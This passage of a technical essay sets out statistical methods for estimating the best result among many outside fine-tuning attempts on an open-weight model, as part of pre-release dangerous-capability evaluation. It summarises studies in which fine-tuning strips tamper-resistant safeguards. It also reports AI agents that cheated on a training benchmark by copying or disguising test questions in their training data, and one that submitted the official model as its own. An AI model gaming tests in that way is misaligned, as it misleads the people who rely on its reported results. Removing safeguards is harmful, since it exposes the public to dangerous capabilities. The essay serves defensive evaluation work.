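|---|---|---|---|
| Best published model | 0 | 3 | 135 |
| Best model held by someone who means harm | 1 | 4 | 150 |
| Best model anyone makes | 1 | 17 | 1,365 |

The range between the lowest and highest estimates is wider than an evaluator's uncertainty should be, because the assumptions behind either estimate are unlikely to all be true. The evaluator can narrow the range by counting and sampling the derivatives of earlier models of similar size. Private attempts are harder to count, but a survey of companies that fine-tune open models would be better than a guess.

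The estimate also needs a time limit. Hugging Face reports that interest in a model usually peaks soon after release and lasts about six weeks on average, but interest in popular models can last much longer. Lambert and Brand compare a model's downloads with a benchmark for its size class, based on the tenth most downloaded model at the same age. After 180 days, gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads as its benchmark. An evaluator who counted only attempts from the first six weeks could miss most of the serious ones on such a model.

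The table doesn't include growth in attempts from AI agents. If agents tripled every kind of attempt in the middle column, the number for the best model held by someone who means harm would rise from four to twelve, and the number for the best model anyone makes would rise from 17 to 51. Copied recipes would bring the number of independent attempts back down.

Even a few outside attempts can matter if they are as good as the developer's. By the symmetry argument, if there are four such attempts and the developer makes one, there is an 80% chance that the best is an outside attempt. With 17 outside attempts, the chance is about 94%. The argument that few malicious actors are competent is therefore most useful to the developer if it means there are no outside attempts, or if the few who try are clearly worse at fine-tuning than the developer.

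## How much results differ from one attempt to the next

An evaluator who expects 17 outside attempts also needs to know how much the final models' scores will differ, because that determines how far the best score could exceed the developer's. The standard deviation measures this spread. It is roughly the typical distance between a score and the average, and its square is the variance.

Scores differ for several reasons. Two runs with identical settings can still have different seeds. People choose different hyperparameters, collect different data and use different training methods. Some teams are more skilled or have better software. Even if two models are equally able, one may do better on a test by luck, which is called test noise. If these sources are independent of one another, their variances add up:

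$$\sigma^2_{\text{observed}}=\sigma^2_{\text{test}}+\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}+\sigma^2_{\text{hyperparameters}}+\sigma^2_{\text{data and method}}+\sigma^2_{\text{team}}.$$

An evaluator can separate the sources of variation by letting one more of them vary at a time. In the table below, each row includes the sources in the rows above it, so the increase in variance from one row to the next comes from the new source. The numbers are invented, except for the test noise. Each test uses its own random set of 150 questions, and the average score is near 50%.

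| What changes | Standard deviation of scores | Variance | Added variance | Standard deviation from the new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the questions (one model, tested repeatedly) | 4.1 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 4.1 |
| Also the seed | 4.5 | 20.3 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Also the hyperparameters | 5.5 | 30.3 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| Also the data and method | 8.0 | 64.0 | 33.8 | 5.8 |
| Also the team | 9.0 | 81.0 | 17.0 | 4.1 |

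The sources' variances add, not their standard deviations, so the largest source matters most. Removing seed variation would lower the total in the last row only from 9.0 to 8.8, while removing variation in data and method would lower it to 6.9.

A developer that repeats its own training with new seeds sees only the variation in the second row. After removing test noise, it would estimate a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, but the true standard deviation between attempts is 8.0.

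### Test noise

A test of 150 questions is a small sample of the questions an evaluator could have asked. If a model would answer a share $p$ of all such questions correctly, its score on $n$ random ones has a standard error (the standard deviation caused by test noise alone) of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{150}}\approx 0.041,$$

or 4.1 percentage points for a model near 50%. Suppose ten attempts score around 50%, with a standard deviation of six points. Their variance is 36, of which test noise accounts for 16.7. The remaining 19.3 corresponds to a real standard deviation of 4.4 points. If the observed standard deviation had been 4.1, the scores would have given no reason to think that the ten models differed at all.

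This correction assumes that each model gets its own random questions, but usually all the models take the same test. An unusually hard set of questions then lowers every score without widening the gaps between models, so subtracting the full 16.7 removes too much. Subtracting only the variation found by retesting one model on the same questions can remove too little. A model that always solves the same half of the questions and never the rest would score 50% every time, although a different set of questions might give it 45% or 55%.

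A better method is to split the questions at random into two halves and score every model on both. Luck on one half is unrelated to luck on the other, so the covariance between the two sets of scores (how much they rise and fall together) estimates the variance in real ability.

An estimate of spread from a few runs is rough. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value with five runs, and from about 0.9 to 1.1 times with 128 runs.

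Asking more questions does not remove errors caused by the way an evaluator asks them. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, examined a model whose developers had tried to suppress its knowledge of dangerous biology. On multiple-choice questions with four options, it scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions to the same model in an ordinary chat format and read the full answers, it scored above 45%. The standard error formula does not account for this roughly 20-point change.

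### Seeds and hyperparameters

The most thorough measurements of training variation concern seeds and hyperparameters. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, tried 1,024 random combinations of hyperparameters in each of three settings: training a small language model from scratch, fine-tuning the existing language model DeBERTaV3 to judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, and training the image classifier ResNet18.

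To isolate the effect of seeds, they took eight of the ResNet18 combinations, ranging from poor to the best, and retrained each 128 times. The scores followed a bell curve for every combination except the worst. Seeds made more difference to the two worst combinations. For the other six, the standard deviation was roughly constant at about 0.12 percentage points, which is less than a fifth of one question on a 150-question test.

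Seeds matter more when the hyperparameters are bad, so the sources of variation are not fully independent. A careless actor's results therefore depend partly on chance. Someone who has found good hyperparameters can expect nearly the same result from every run, at least with this model.

Lourie and colleagues also found a simple pattern among good hyperparameters. Write $Y$ for the score with hyperparameters $x$, $g(x)$ for the average over seeds, and $E$ for the seed noise. Then

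$$Y=g(x)+E,$$

where $g(x)$ is shaped like a smooth bowl around the best combination when a lower score is better, as with error rates. The pattern held for 34% of the random combinations for ResNet18, 44% for the small language model and 57% for DeBERTaV3. A random search therefore usually finds this region within a few tries. After that, it can only move closer to the bottom of the bowl, and the gains shrink. The same pattern leads to a formula for estimating rare high results from a few runs.

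Careful hyperparameter tuning is a good reason to trust a developer, because two competent teams with the same data and method, and enough runs to search properly, should end up with similar scores. Each team also keeps its best run, which reduces the differences further. If the scores of single runs follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of the best of ten independent runs is only 0.59 times that of a single run. Much of the variation between runs therefore raises the average score across attempts instead of making attempts differ.

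But the models are small. The language model trained from scratch has 33 million parameters, about 3,500 times fewer than gpt-oss-120b. Only the DeBERTaV3 experiment involved fine-tuning, and the 128 retrainings were of an image classifier. None of the three settings resembles reinforcement learning on long tasks such as breaking into a network, where one early success can change what the model trains on next. I expect seeds to matter more there, though these experiments don't measure how much more.

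### Larger differences in tests of safeguards

Researchers who test whether fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards have repeated runs on larger language models. Most of their tests measure the model's willingness to comply with harmful requests, and some measure whether suppressed knowledge comes back. Neither kind measures new ability, so the results are useful here only as evidence of how much runs can differ.

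Qi and colleagues studied two methods meant to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. The creators of the first, RepNoise, had tested it with the training data in a fixed order, so repeating their test always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data with five seeds and otherwise kept the procedure the same. The published result was within the range of the five new ones, but in some settings the most harmful of the five models was almost as harmful as one without RepNoise.

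The second method, TAR, comes from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024). Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original fine-tuning tests on a model with suppressed biology knowledge. In the published results, two of these tests had left the model at the level of guessing, and the third had raised its score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each test with five seeds, the best score was above 60% in all three, close to the model's score before TAR. The published results were again within the new ranges, but the best of five runs reversed the conclusion that the safeguard held.

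Changing only the seed changed some scores by more than 30 points, compared with a standard deviation of 0.12 points for the image classifier. Qi and colleagues traced much of TAR's effect to unstable training in the first few steps. If some runs recover from that instability and others don't, the scores form two groups, and a single standard deviation describes them poorly. Ordinary fine-tuning for a new skill may be much more stable, since it doesn't have to overcome a defence designed to disrupt it.

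Tamirisa and colleagues later confirmed the variation by repeating one fine-tuning test five times with the data in different orders. The five runs were almost identical for the first 500 training steps, then diverged over the next 500. An evaluator who measures seed variation in short runs could therefore underestimate it for an actor who trains longer.

Tamirisa and colleagues also explain why they had missed the variation at first. A software library had replaced their chosen seeds with a default, so their repeated tests didn't vary the data order as intended. An evaluator whose repeated runs agree unusually well should check that the seeds changed.

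The training software also affected the results. When Qi and colleagues used a standard library instead of the original researchers' code, with nominally the same settings, fine-tuning generally succeeded more often and more consistently. Two teams that report the same data, method and hyperparameters can get different results because their code handles details differently.

Testing many hyperparameter settings can make attempts look more varied than they are. Qi and colleagues point out that the original evaluation of TAR counted 28 "adversaries", but for biology, 20 of them used the same general approach on the same dataset. The evaluation's main results also averaged over all 28. An average describes a typical attempt but hides the few that succeed.

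Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched more systematically in *TamperBench*, running 40 trials for each combination of 21 open-weight models, of up to about eight billion parameters, and nine ways of removing safeguards. For each combination, they reported the most compliant result among the trials that kept at least 90% of the model's original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the highest score could belong to a model that complies with every request but can no longer do much. When the search ignored the limit, one model's general score fell from 59% to 18%.

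After the search, every model scored above 0.74 with its most successful method, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines compliance with answer quality. The six methods of deliberate harmful fine-tuning averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 across the 21 models. Careful tuning seems to have brought quite different methods to similar results.

That supports the view that a strong search by one developer can be enough, but mainly for removing refusals. The models already had the knowledge to answer, and scores close to the top of the scale have little room to differ. Teaching a model something it can't yet do may depend much more on the choice of data. The reported scores are also the best of 40 trials, so they don't show how much the trials varied.

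### AI agents that choose their own data

Rank and colleagues' experiment with AI agents is closer to the case an evaluator cares about, because data and method could also vary. The agents tried to raise four small models' scores on seven tests, in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. The best agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the developers' official instruction-tuned versions.

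Much of the agents' improvement may have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format. The untrained models scored 18.1% when Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt.

Rank and colleagues ran ten of the agent configurations three times each, which makes it possible to separate repeated attempts by one agent from differences between agents. The average variance among an agent's own three results is 6.4, for a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The ten agents' average scores have a variance of 7.6. Each of these averages still contains some run-to-run variation, but only a third as much as a single run, so the variance between agents is

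$$7.6-\frac{6.4}{3}\approx 5.4,$$

and the standard deviation is about 2.3 points. One agent repeating its whole attempt thus varied about as much as different agents did.

This is a small sample, and results vary more on individual tests than in the average over many tests. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, averaged 41.0% on school arithmetic with a standard deviation of 19.3 points, and 24.7% on programming with a standard deviation of 13.1 points. An evaluator concerned with one dangerous ability needs the spread on tests of that ability, because in an overall average, high scores on some tests offset low scores on others.

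#### Where agents beat the official models

Rank and colleagues highlight three cases in which an agent's model beat the official version on a single test.

| Small model | Test | Agent's version | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Calling software functions correctly | 89% | 67% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Calling software functions correctly | 91% | 84% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Graduate-level science questions | 33% | 31% |

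The science result is weak evidence because the agent's lead could be luck. The test has 448 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The function-calling differences are larger, and they show that a short effort on one task can beat a much longer effort on many tasks.

However, the developer trained the official version for conversation, safety, several languages and many other purposes. In an elicitation run to test for danger, it would aim its training at one ability, as the agents did, and might have beaten them easily. The agents' low average also doesn't show that outsiders fall far behind a developer's elicitation, since official training can take thousands of hours of chip time and the agents had ten. An evaluator therefore can't learn much from this comparison about the developer's head start, which is how far its own result lies above the average outside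 attempt.

#### Cheating and the measured spread

Another language model checked the agents' work for cheating. In a later round of the experiment, it raised 23 flags for training on test material, across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 of these flags in 84 runs, though it also had the highest average score. Some agents copied the test questions directly into their training data, while others disguised them as new examples. In a separate case, an agent gave up on training and submitted the official model as its own.

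Cheating makes the largest win in the table less convincing. The agent behind the 89% score, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, repeatedly trained models on questions from the same function-calling test, and the checkers caught it doing so with three of the four small models. The 89% score may be legitimate, but confirming it would require an independent test with new questions.

The penalties also affect the measured spread. A flagged run received the untrained model's score, which averaged 1.5% on function calling. This agent averaged 30.8% on that test over three runs, with a standard deviation of 50.8 points. Two scores of 1.5% and one of about 89% would produce almost exactly those numbers. If that is what happened, the standard deviation mostly reflects whether a run failed or was penalized, and an evaluator could not use it to predict how much honest attempts differ.

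Newer agents have raised the average a good deal. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper on a system of several cooperating agents, reports averages of 36.2% for an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for its own system, compared with the same 51.1% for the official versions. On function calling, the GPT-5.6 Sol agent averaged 94.4% across the four small models, compared with 85.0% for the official ones. The authors tested each final model three times, which reduces test noise but doesn't show how much the results would change if the system repeated the whole attempt.

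### Data and method

Test noise is the best understood source of variation, because an evaluator can calculate much of it before training anything. Among training choices, the effect of the seed is the best measured, at least for small models with good hyperparameters. The effects of data and method are probably the least understood, because researchers can automatically repeat a run with hundreds of different seeds, but somebody has to devise each new way to teach the task.

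The agent experiments suggest that this source of variation can be large. The same language model gets very different scores depending on the software that organises its work.

| Language model used as the agent | Software around it | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | OpenCode, a general system | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Codex CLI, OpenAI's own system | 19.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | OpenCode | 7.5% |
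| GLM-4.7 | ANDES, with a tool for creating training data | 33.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Code, Anthropic's own system | 31.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | TrainExplorer | 39.0% |

The 26-point difference for GLM-4.7 is the most striking, and better data is a likely reason. But the two results come from different studies, which may have differed in more than the data tool. The GLM-5.2 results come from a single protocol and differ by 7.3 points.

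*TrainExplorer* also gives a possible explanation for that smaller difference. Its system first searches a library of more than 300 research papers for methods, then changes one part of the training at a time. It changed the training objective or data source from one run to the next 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. In one comparison on competition mathematics, Claude Code stopped improving after five hours, while TrainExplorer's score rose from 13% to 33% over the next five. Removing the initial search lowered the average score by 5.3 points in a test with one of the small models.

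Most agents settle on a method early. Rank and colleagues found that all of their agents relied mainly on training the model to imitate example answers, although they could use any method. Only the Claude agents sometimes added reinforcement learning. The agents' results may therefore vary less than the results of human teams with different backgrounds would.

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss provides some evidence in the other direction, since one team's alternative methods in cybersecurity added little. If weakness on long tasks is holding the model back, many teams could try different data and all get stuck at about the same level. A single strong evaluation would then be much more reliable.

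The sources covered here include no measurement of how much results differ between separate, skilled teams trying to give a large open-weight model a dangerous ability. An evaluator should therefore use extra runs to try different data and methods instead of mostly repeating the same training. With 40 runs, for instance, it could test ten substantially different approaches, using three runs of each to tune the hyperparameters and a fourth to repeat the best of those three with a new seed. That would give a rough estimate of the spread between approaches and some check on the effect of seeds. Running one approach with 40 seeds would precisely estimate only the variation between seeds, which may be the smallest source of variation.

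The ten approaches would still come from one team. To measure differences between teams, the evaluator needs results from separate teams, such as those in a contest where everyone trains for the same task.

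## Calculating the best result of many attempts

Once an evaluator has estimated how many attempts there will be and how much their results differ, it can calculate the likely best result. Suppose a developer fine-tunes its model and gets 52% on a proxy test with a capability threshold of 60%, and suppose outside attempts will average 46%. The evaluator wants to estimate the best outside result and the probability that at least one attempt passes 60%.

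Let $F(y)$ be the probability that one attempt scores $y$ or less. The best of $n$ attempts scores $y$ or less only if all of them do, so if the attempts are independent,

$$P(\text{best} \le y) = F(y)^n.$$

*Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) uses this formula for the best of several runs with random hyperparameters, but the formula works equally well for whole attempts.

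The chance of passing a threshold follows directly. If each attempt has probability $p$ of passing, then

$$P(\text{at least one passes}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 1% in ten attempts and 63% in a thousand. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same reasoning to find the chance that at least one query to a deployed model is riskier than a chosen limit.

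### When scores follow a bell curve

To put numbers on the example, we need a shape for $F$. The normal distribution, or bell curve, is the usual starting point, though nobody knows whether it describes the highest fine-tuning results well. With $\varphi$ for the standard normal density and $\Phi$ for its cumulative probability, the expected maximum in standard deviations above the average is

$$m_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\; n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx.$$

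The integral averages $x$ over every way that one of the $n$ attempts can score $x$ while the other $n-1$ score less. It has no simple general solution, but a computer can evaluate it in a few lines. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives code for the expected gap between the best and the worst of $n$ scores, which is exactly $2m_n$ because the curve is symmetric. For a pocket calculator, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer

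$$m_n\approx(0.2069\,\ln\ln n+0.942)^4.$$

An evaluator needs only one value of $m_n$ for each $n$. As Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, points out, multiplying it by the standard deviation $\sigma$ and adding the average $\mu$ gives the answer for any other normal distribution:

$$E[\text{best}]=\mu+\sigma m_n.$$

The example then gives the following results for two possible standard deviations between attempts, 3 points and 5 points.

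| Attempts | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | Expected best if $\sigma=3$ | Chance that any passes 60 if $\sigma=3$ | Expected best if $\sigma=5$ | Chance that any passes 60 if $\sigma=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 50.6 | 0.0015% | 53.7 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 53.5 | 0.015% | 58.5 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 55.7 | 0.15% | 62.2 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 57.6 | 1.5% | 65.3 | over 99.9% |

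An expected best result below the threshold does not make a model safe. With 100 attempts and a standard deviation of 5, the expected best is 58.5, but there is a 23% chance that at least one attempt passes the threshold of 60.

#### Why more attempts add so little

Going from 10 attempts to 100 raises the expected best result by 0.97 standard deviations. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds another 0.73, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 0.61.

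The best result grows slowly with the number of attempts because high scores become rare at an increasing rate. About one attempt in 44 lies more than two standard deviations above the average, one in 741 more than three, and one in 31,600 more than four. Moving from two to three standard deviations therefore makes a result 17 times rarer, and moving from three to four makes it another 43 times rarer. The best of $n$ attempts lies roughly at the score that one attempt in $n$ exceeds. The share of attempts more than $x$ standard deviations above the average falls roughly like $e^{-x^2/2}$, and setting this equal to $1/n$ gives $x\approx\sqrt{2\ln n}$. This formula accounts for the slow growth, but its estimates are too high for practical use. For 1,000 attempts it gives 3.72 instead of 3.24.

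#### Why the spread matters more than the count

The standard deviation multiplies $m_n$, so with 1,000 attempts, raising it from 3 to 4 points raises the expected best by 3.2 points, to 59.0. Reaching 59.0 with a standard deviation of 3 would take about 73,000 attempts. The contrast is even greater for the chance of passing 60. An even chance that at least one attempt passes takes about 270 attempts at a standard deviation of 5 and about 450,000 at 3.

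If the estimated number of attempts is wrong by a factor of two, the expected best result of around 1,000 attempts changes by only about 0.2 standard deviations. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore spend most of it on measuring how much results vary between attempts.

If the standard deviation remains uncertain, the evaluator should calculate the chance of passing for each plausible value and average the results, instead of calculating it once for the average standard deviation. For example, if standard deviations of 3 and 5 are equally likely, the chance that any of 1,000 attempts passes 60 is about 46%, the average of 0.15% and 92%. Using a single standard deviation of 4 would give only 21%.

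If the evaluator knows the spread and the average, the best score is quite predictable. By the second formula from Balakrishnan and colleagues, the best of 1,000 attempts has a standard deviation 0.35 times that of a single attempt, or about 1.8 points when single attempts have a standard deviation of 5 points. The winner is much harder to predict. *The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026) shows that if a contest among $n$ equally good, independent candidates is held twice, the same candidate wins both times with probability only $1/n$, even though the two winning scores are usually close. An evaluator therefore cannot replace the calculation by testing only the team that seems most likely to win.

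### The developer's head start

The developer's own score hasn't entered the calculation yet, because the example gives the average of the outside attempts. Before release, an evaluator usually knows the developer's score, $D$, and has to guess how far above the outside average it lies. Let $h$ be the developer's head start in standard deviations between attempts. The outside average is then $D-h\sigma$, and

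$$E[\text{best}]=D+\sigma(m_n-h).$$

The developer's result of 52 is 6 points above the outside average. This lead, $h$, is 2 standard deviations if the standard deviation of outside attempts is 3 points, and 1.2 if it is 5 points. The expected best of $n$ outside attempts is $m_n$ standard deviations above the outside average, so it beats the developer's result once $m_n$ exceeds $h$.

| Head start, in standard deviations | Share of outside attempts that beat the developer | Attempts whose expected best equals the developer's result | Attempts for an even chance that one beats it |
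|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 27 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 450 | 513 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 18,000 | 22,000 |

The effect of a head start is the strongest quantitative case for trusting one very good attempt. With 17 serious outside attempts, the earlier middle estimate for biology, a developer with no head start has a 94% chance of being beaten. A head start of two standard deviations reduces that chance to 32%, and a head start of three reduces it to about 2%. If we count only the four attempts available to someone who means harm, the chance is 9% with a head start of two standard deviations and 0.5% with three.

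A large head start for the developer can also offset a large spread in outside results. In the example with a standard deviation of 5, suppose the outside average were 37 instead of 46, which would put the developer's 52 three standard deviations above it. The expected best of 1,000 attempts would fall from 62.2 to 53.2, and the chance that any attempt passes 60 would fall from 92% to 0.2%. With no head start, meaning an outside average of 52, even a standard deviation of 3 would give an expected best of 61.7 and a 98% chance that at least one attempt passes 60.

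A developer probably has some advantage over outside actors. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss with what it calls its "field-leading training stack", and few outside actors have anything similar. But no one has measured how large this advantage is in standard deviations, and a developer that claims an advantage of three standard deviations is claiming to beat about 740 out of 741 outside attempts.

That claim may well be true if the developer is compared with everyone who fine-tunes the model, including hobbyists who spend only an afternoon on it. But the seventeen attempts are only those by actors with skill and resources comparable to the developer's, and it is hard to see why the developer would be three standard deviations better than these actors. An evaluator who leaves weak attempts out of the count cannot also use them to justify assuming that the developer has a large advantage.

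A head start can also shrink after release. If better public tools raise the outside average from 46 to 50 while the standard deviation stays at 3, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts scores above 60 rises from 0.15% to about 35%.

### Shared recipes and a shared base model

Outside actors copy one another's methods, so their results tend to be correlated. Laufer and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent, as we would expect if people follow the same methods. This is weak evidence, though, because they compared labels such as license, language and task, not the training itself.

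A common-factor model describes this kind of dependence. It divides each attempt's difference from the average into one part that all attempts share and one part of its own. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two attempts, then

$$\text{score}_i=\mu+\sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z_0+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i\right),$$

where $Z_0$ is the shared part, $Z_i$ belongs to attempt $i$ alone, and all of them are independent standard normal variables. Since $Z_0$ is the same for everyone, the attempt with the highest $Z_i$ has the best score. Biau derives the result:

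$$\text{best}=\mu+\sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z_0+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\max_i Z_i\right),\qquad E[\text{best}]=\mu+\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_n.$$

*Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) had already shown how to calculate such averages for any correlation from the averages for independent scores.

With 1,000 attempts and a correlation of 0.5, the expected best is $0.707\times3.24=2.29$ standard deviations above average, compared with 3.24 if the attempts were independent. About 56 independent attempts would have the same expected best, so the effective number of attempts is about 56. That number is about 320 for a correlation of 0.2 and about 8 for 0.8.

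Statisticians also use a different effective number, which measures how precisely correlated results determine an average. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in AI-assisted science, shows that this number levels off at $1/\rho$ as results are added, where $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, it never exceeds two. An evaluator who used it here would treat 1,000 attempts as about two and greatly underestimate the best result.

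The effective number for the expected maximum reproduces the average best result but misses the possibility that the shared part is unusually high and raises every result. In the example with a standard deviation of 5 and a correlation of 0.5, the expected best of 1,000 attempts is 57.5, the same as for 56 independent attempts. Those 56 would have a 13% chance of producing a result above 60, but the true chance for the 1,000 correlated attempts is about 25%.

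To calculate the 25%, we first fix the shared part at one value. The scores are then independent, as *Mirror and knockoff+ thresholds under dependence* (2026) explains for the same model in statistical testing, so the ordinary formula gives the chance for that value. We then average these chances over all possible values of the shared part. Three of those values show how much the chance depends on the shared part.

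| Shared part | Average outside score | Chance that any of 1,000 attempts passes 60 |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 42.5 | 0.04% |
| Average | 46.0 | 3.7% |
| One standard deviation above average | 49.5 | 79% |

Suppose the shared part is a training recipe that everybody uses. If the evaluator runs 1,000 attempts with today's recipe, it learns the average for this recipe and a standard deviation of about 3.5 points around it. More attempts with the same recipe would make both figures more precise, but the evaluator would need to try different recipes to learn what happens when somebody publishes a better one and everyone switches to it.

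All attempts, including the developer's, start from the same base model, so the result of any attempt already reflects that model's strengths and weaknesses. The base model's effect is an unknown shared part of the results only if the evaluator took the outside average from attempts on an earlier model.

The evaluator also has to check which standard deviation it has measured. A standard deviation measured across attempts that share a recipe is already $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so multiplying it by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ again would make the estimate too low.

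Attempts can also overlap without all sharing one recipe, for example if actors choose from the same set of methods. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether to add extra pre-training, and each raises or lowers the score by an independent, normally distributed amount. There are 1,024 possible combinations, many of which differ in only one or two choices. By Biau's formula for this case, the best combination is on average $\sqrt{20/\pi}=2.52$ standard deviations above the mean, about the same as the best of 105 independent attempts. Once someone has found it, improving on it requires a method outside the set.

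### Many weak actors and a few strong ones

A single bell curve also does not show differences in skill. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 outside attempts come from weak actors and average 45.5, while 100 come from strong actors and average 50.5, and each group has a standard deviation of 3. The overall average is still 46, but the overall standard deviation is 3.35.

Because the attempts are independent, the probability that none of them passes 60 is the product of the probabilities for the two groups:

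$$P(\text{at least one passes})=1-(1-p_{\text{weak}})^{900}(1-p_{\text{strong}})^{100}.$$

This comes to 7.5%. A single bell curve with the same average and standard deviation would give 1.5%, so fitting one curve to everybody would understate the risk by a factor of five.

Nearly all of the 7.5% comes from the strong actors, and without the 900 weak attempts it would still be 7.4%. Gwern explains that, in general, a modest difference between two groups' averages produces a very large difference in how often they pass a high threshold. Here, a strong attempt is about 20 times as likely as a weak one to beat the developer's 52, but more than 1,000 times as likely to pass 60.

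The evaluator should therefore count strong attempts carefully, but a rough count of weak ones is enough. A random sample of 30 attempts would contain only about three strong ones, far too few to estimate the spread of the strong group's results, so it is better to look for strong actors directly.

Ignoring the weak group is safe only if its results don't vary too much. Careless training can be erratic, and if the weak attempts had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 3, there would be an 81% chance that at least one of them produced a result above 60.

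### Actors who build on one another's models

The calculations so far assume that each actor starts from the developer's released model. But an actor can also download the best existing derivative and improve it further. The family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, already had five generations when Laufer and colleagues recorded it. If improvements accumulate, the maximum calculated for independent attempts underestimates the best result.

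Suppose outside actors work in rounds of 100 attempts. Attempts in the first round start from the released model, and their scores average 46 with a standard deviation of 3, so the expected best score is 53.5. Everyone in the second round starts from that best model. Their changes have an average effect of zero, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard deviation halves again in each later round, as the easy improvements run out.

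| Round | Total attempts | Standard deviation of the changes | Expected best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3 | 53.5 |
| 2 | 200 | 1.5 | 57.3 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.75 | 59.2 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.375 | 60.1 |

Four rounds of 100 attempts, each starting from the best result of the round before, reach the threshold on average. Even 10,000 separate attempts with the same initial spread would reach only 57.6. The rounds get further because their gains add up, while picking the best of 400 separate attempts gives a single gain only slightly larger than that of one round.

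The result depends on how quickly the improvements shrink from round to round. If the standard deviation fell to a fifth of its previous value in each round, the expected best would never exceed 55.4, which is slightly below the expected best of 1,000 separate attempts. For the expected best to reach 60, the standard deviation in each round would have to be at least 46% of the previous round's. The example also assumes that actors publish their best models and that others can tell which one is best.

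Building on earlier results can save many runs even within one attempt. An actor that tries random combinations of the ten yes-or-no choices may need hundreds of runs to find the best combination. If the effects add up and the actor can measure them exactly, it can instead change one choice at a time and keep each change that helps. That takes eleven runs, one for the starting combination and one for each choice.

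Programming contests are a good setting for studying how people build on one another's work. *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* analyses 19 contests run by the software company MathWorks, in which 1,964 participants submitted 45,793 valid entries. Each entry appeared online with its score, and anyone could copy it. As its title indicates, the study attributes the growth in knowledge to participants who learned flexibly rather than always copying or always trying something new. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* describes the wider phenomenon of a population gradually building solutions that no single person could have invented.

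Fine-tuners have less information to work from than these contestants did. A model's weights don't reveal the data or method used to train it, its description may be automatically generated, and no common scoreboard ranks models by a dangerous ability.

Merging existing models takes the least compute of any way to combine separate attempts. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested six merging methods on four base models of three to eight billion parameters. For each base model, they merged random selections from 12 fine-tuned versions that other people had published and averaged the results over 16 tests. Only the simplest method, Task Arithmetic, reliably produced a model better than any of the versions that went into it. It subtracts the base model's weights from each version's weights and adds all of these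 differences to the base model.

The improvement was generally below 1%, which suggests that separate attempts don't combine easily. However, the 12 versions had different purposes, and the tests covered general knowledge and reasoning. Versions trained for the same dangerous skill might combine better, or they might have learned the same things and gain nothing from merging. Merging is also only one way to build on earlier work. An actor who continues to train the best available model on new data that targets its remaining errors could gain much more than one who only averages or adds weights.

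## Estimating rare high results from a few runs

To calculate the best score among 1,000 attempts, an evaluator has to know how often attempts reach very high scores. Before release, it may have only ten or twenty runs. If one attempt in 1,000 would pass the threshold, there is a 98% chance that none of twenty runs will pass, and the evaluator then has to estimate the success rate without having seen a success.

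Each run here has to represent a whole outside attempt, so the runs should differ in data and method as well as seed. Several methods can estimate the best score among 1,000 attempts from such a sample. Those that assume little about the shape of the score distribution need thousands of runs, while those that need only a few dozen depend on assumptions that so few runs can hardly test. The examples below keep the earlier threshold of 60 and outside average of 46.

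### Counting passes

The most cautious method looks only at whether each run passed the threshold. Suppose none of $N$ independent runs did. The 95% upper bound on the chance $p$ that a single attempt passes is the value at which such a clean record would have had a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^N=0.05.$$

With 20 runs, the bound is about 14%. If the true chance were that high, four attempts would have a 45% chance of producing at least one pass, and 17 attempts would have a 92% chance.

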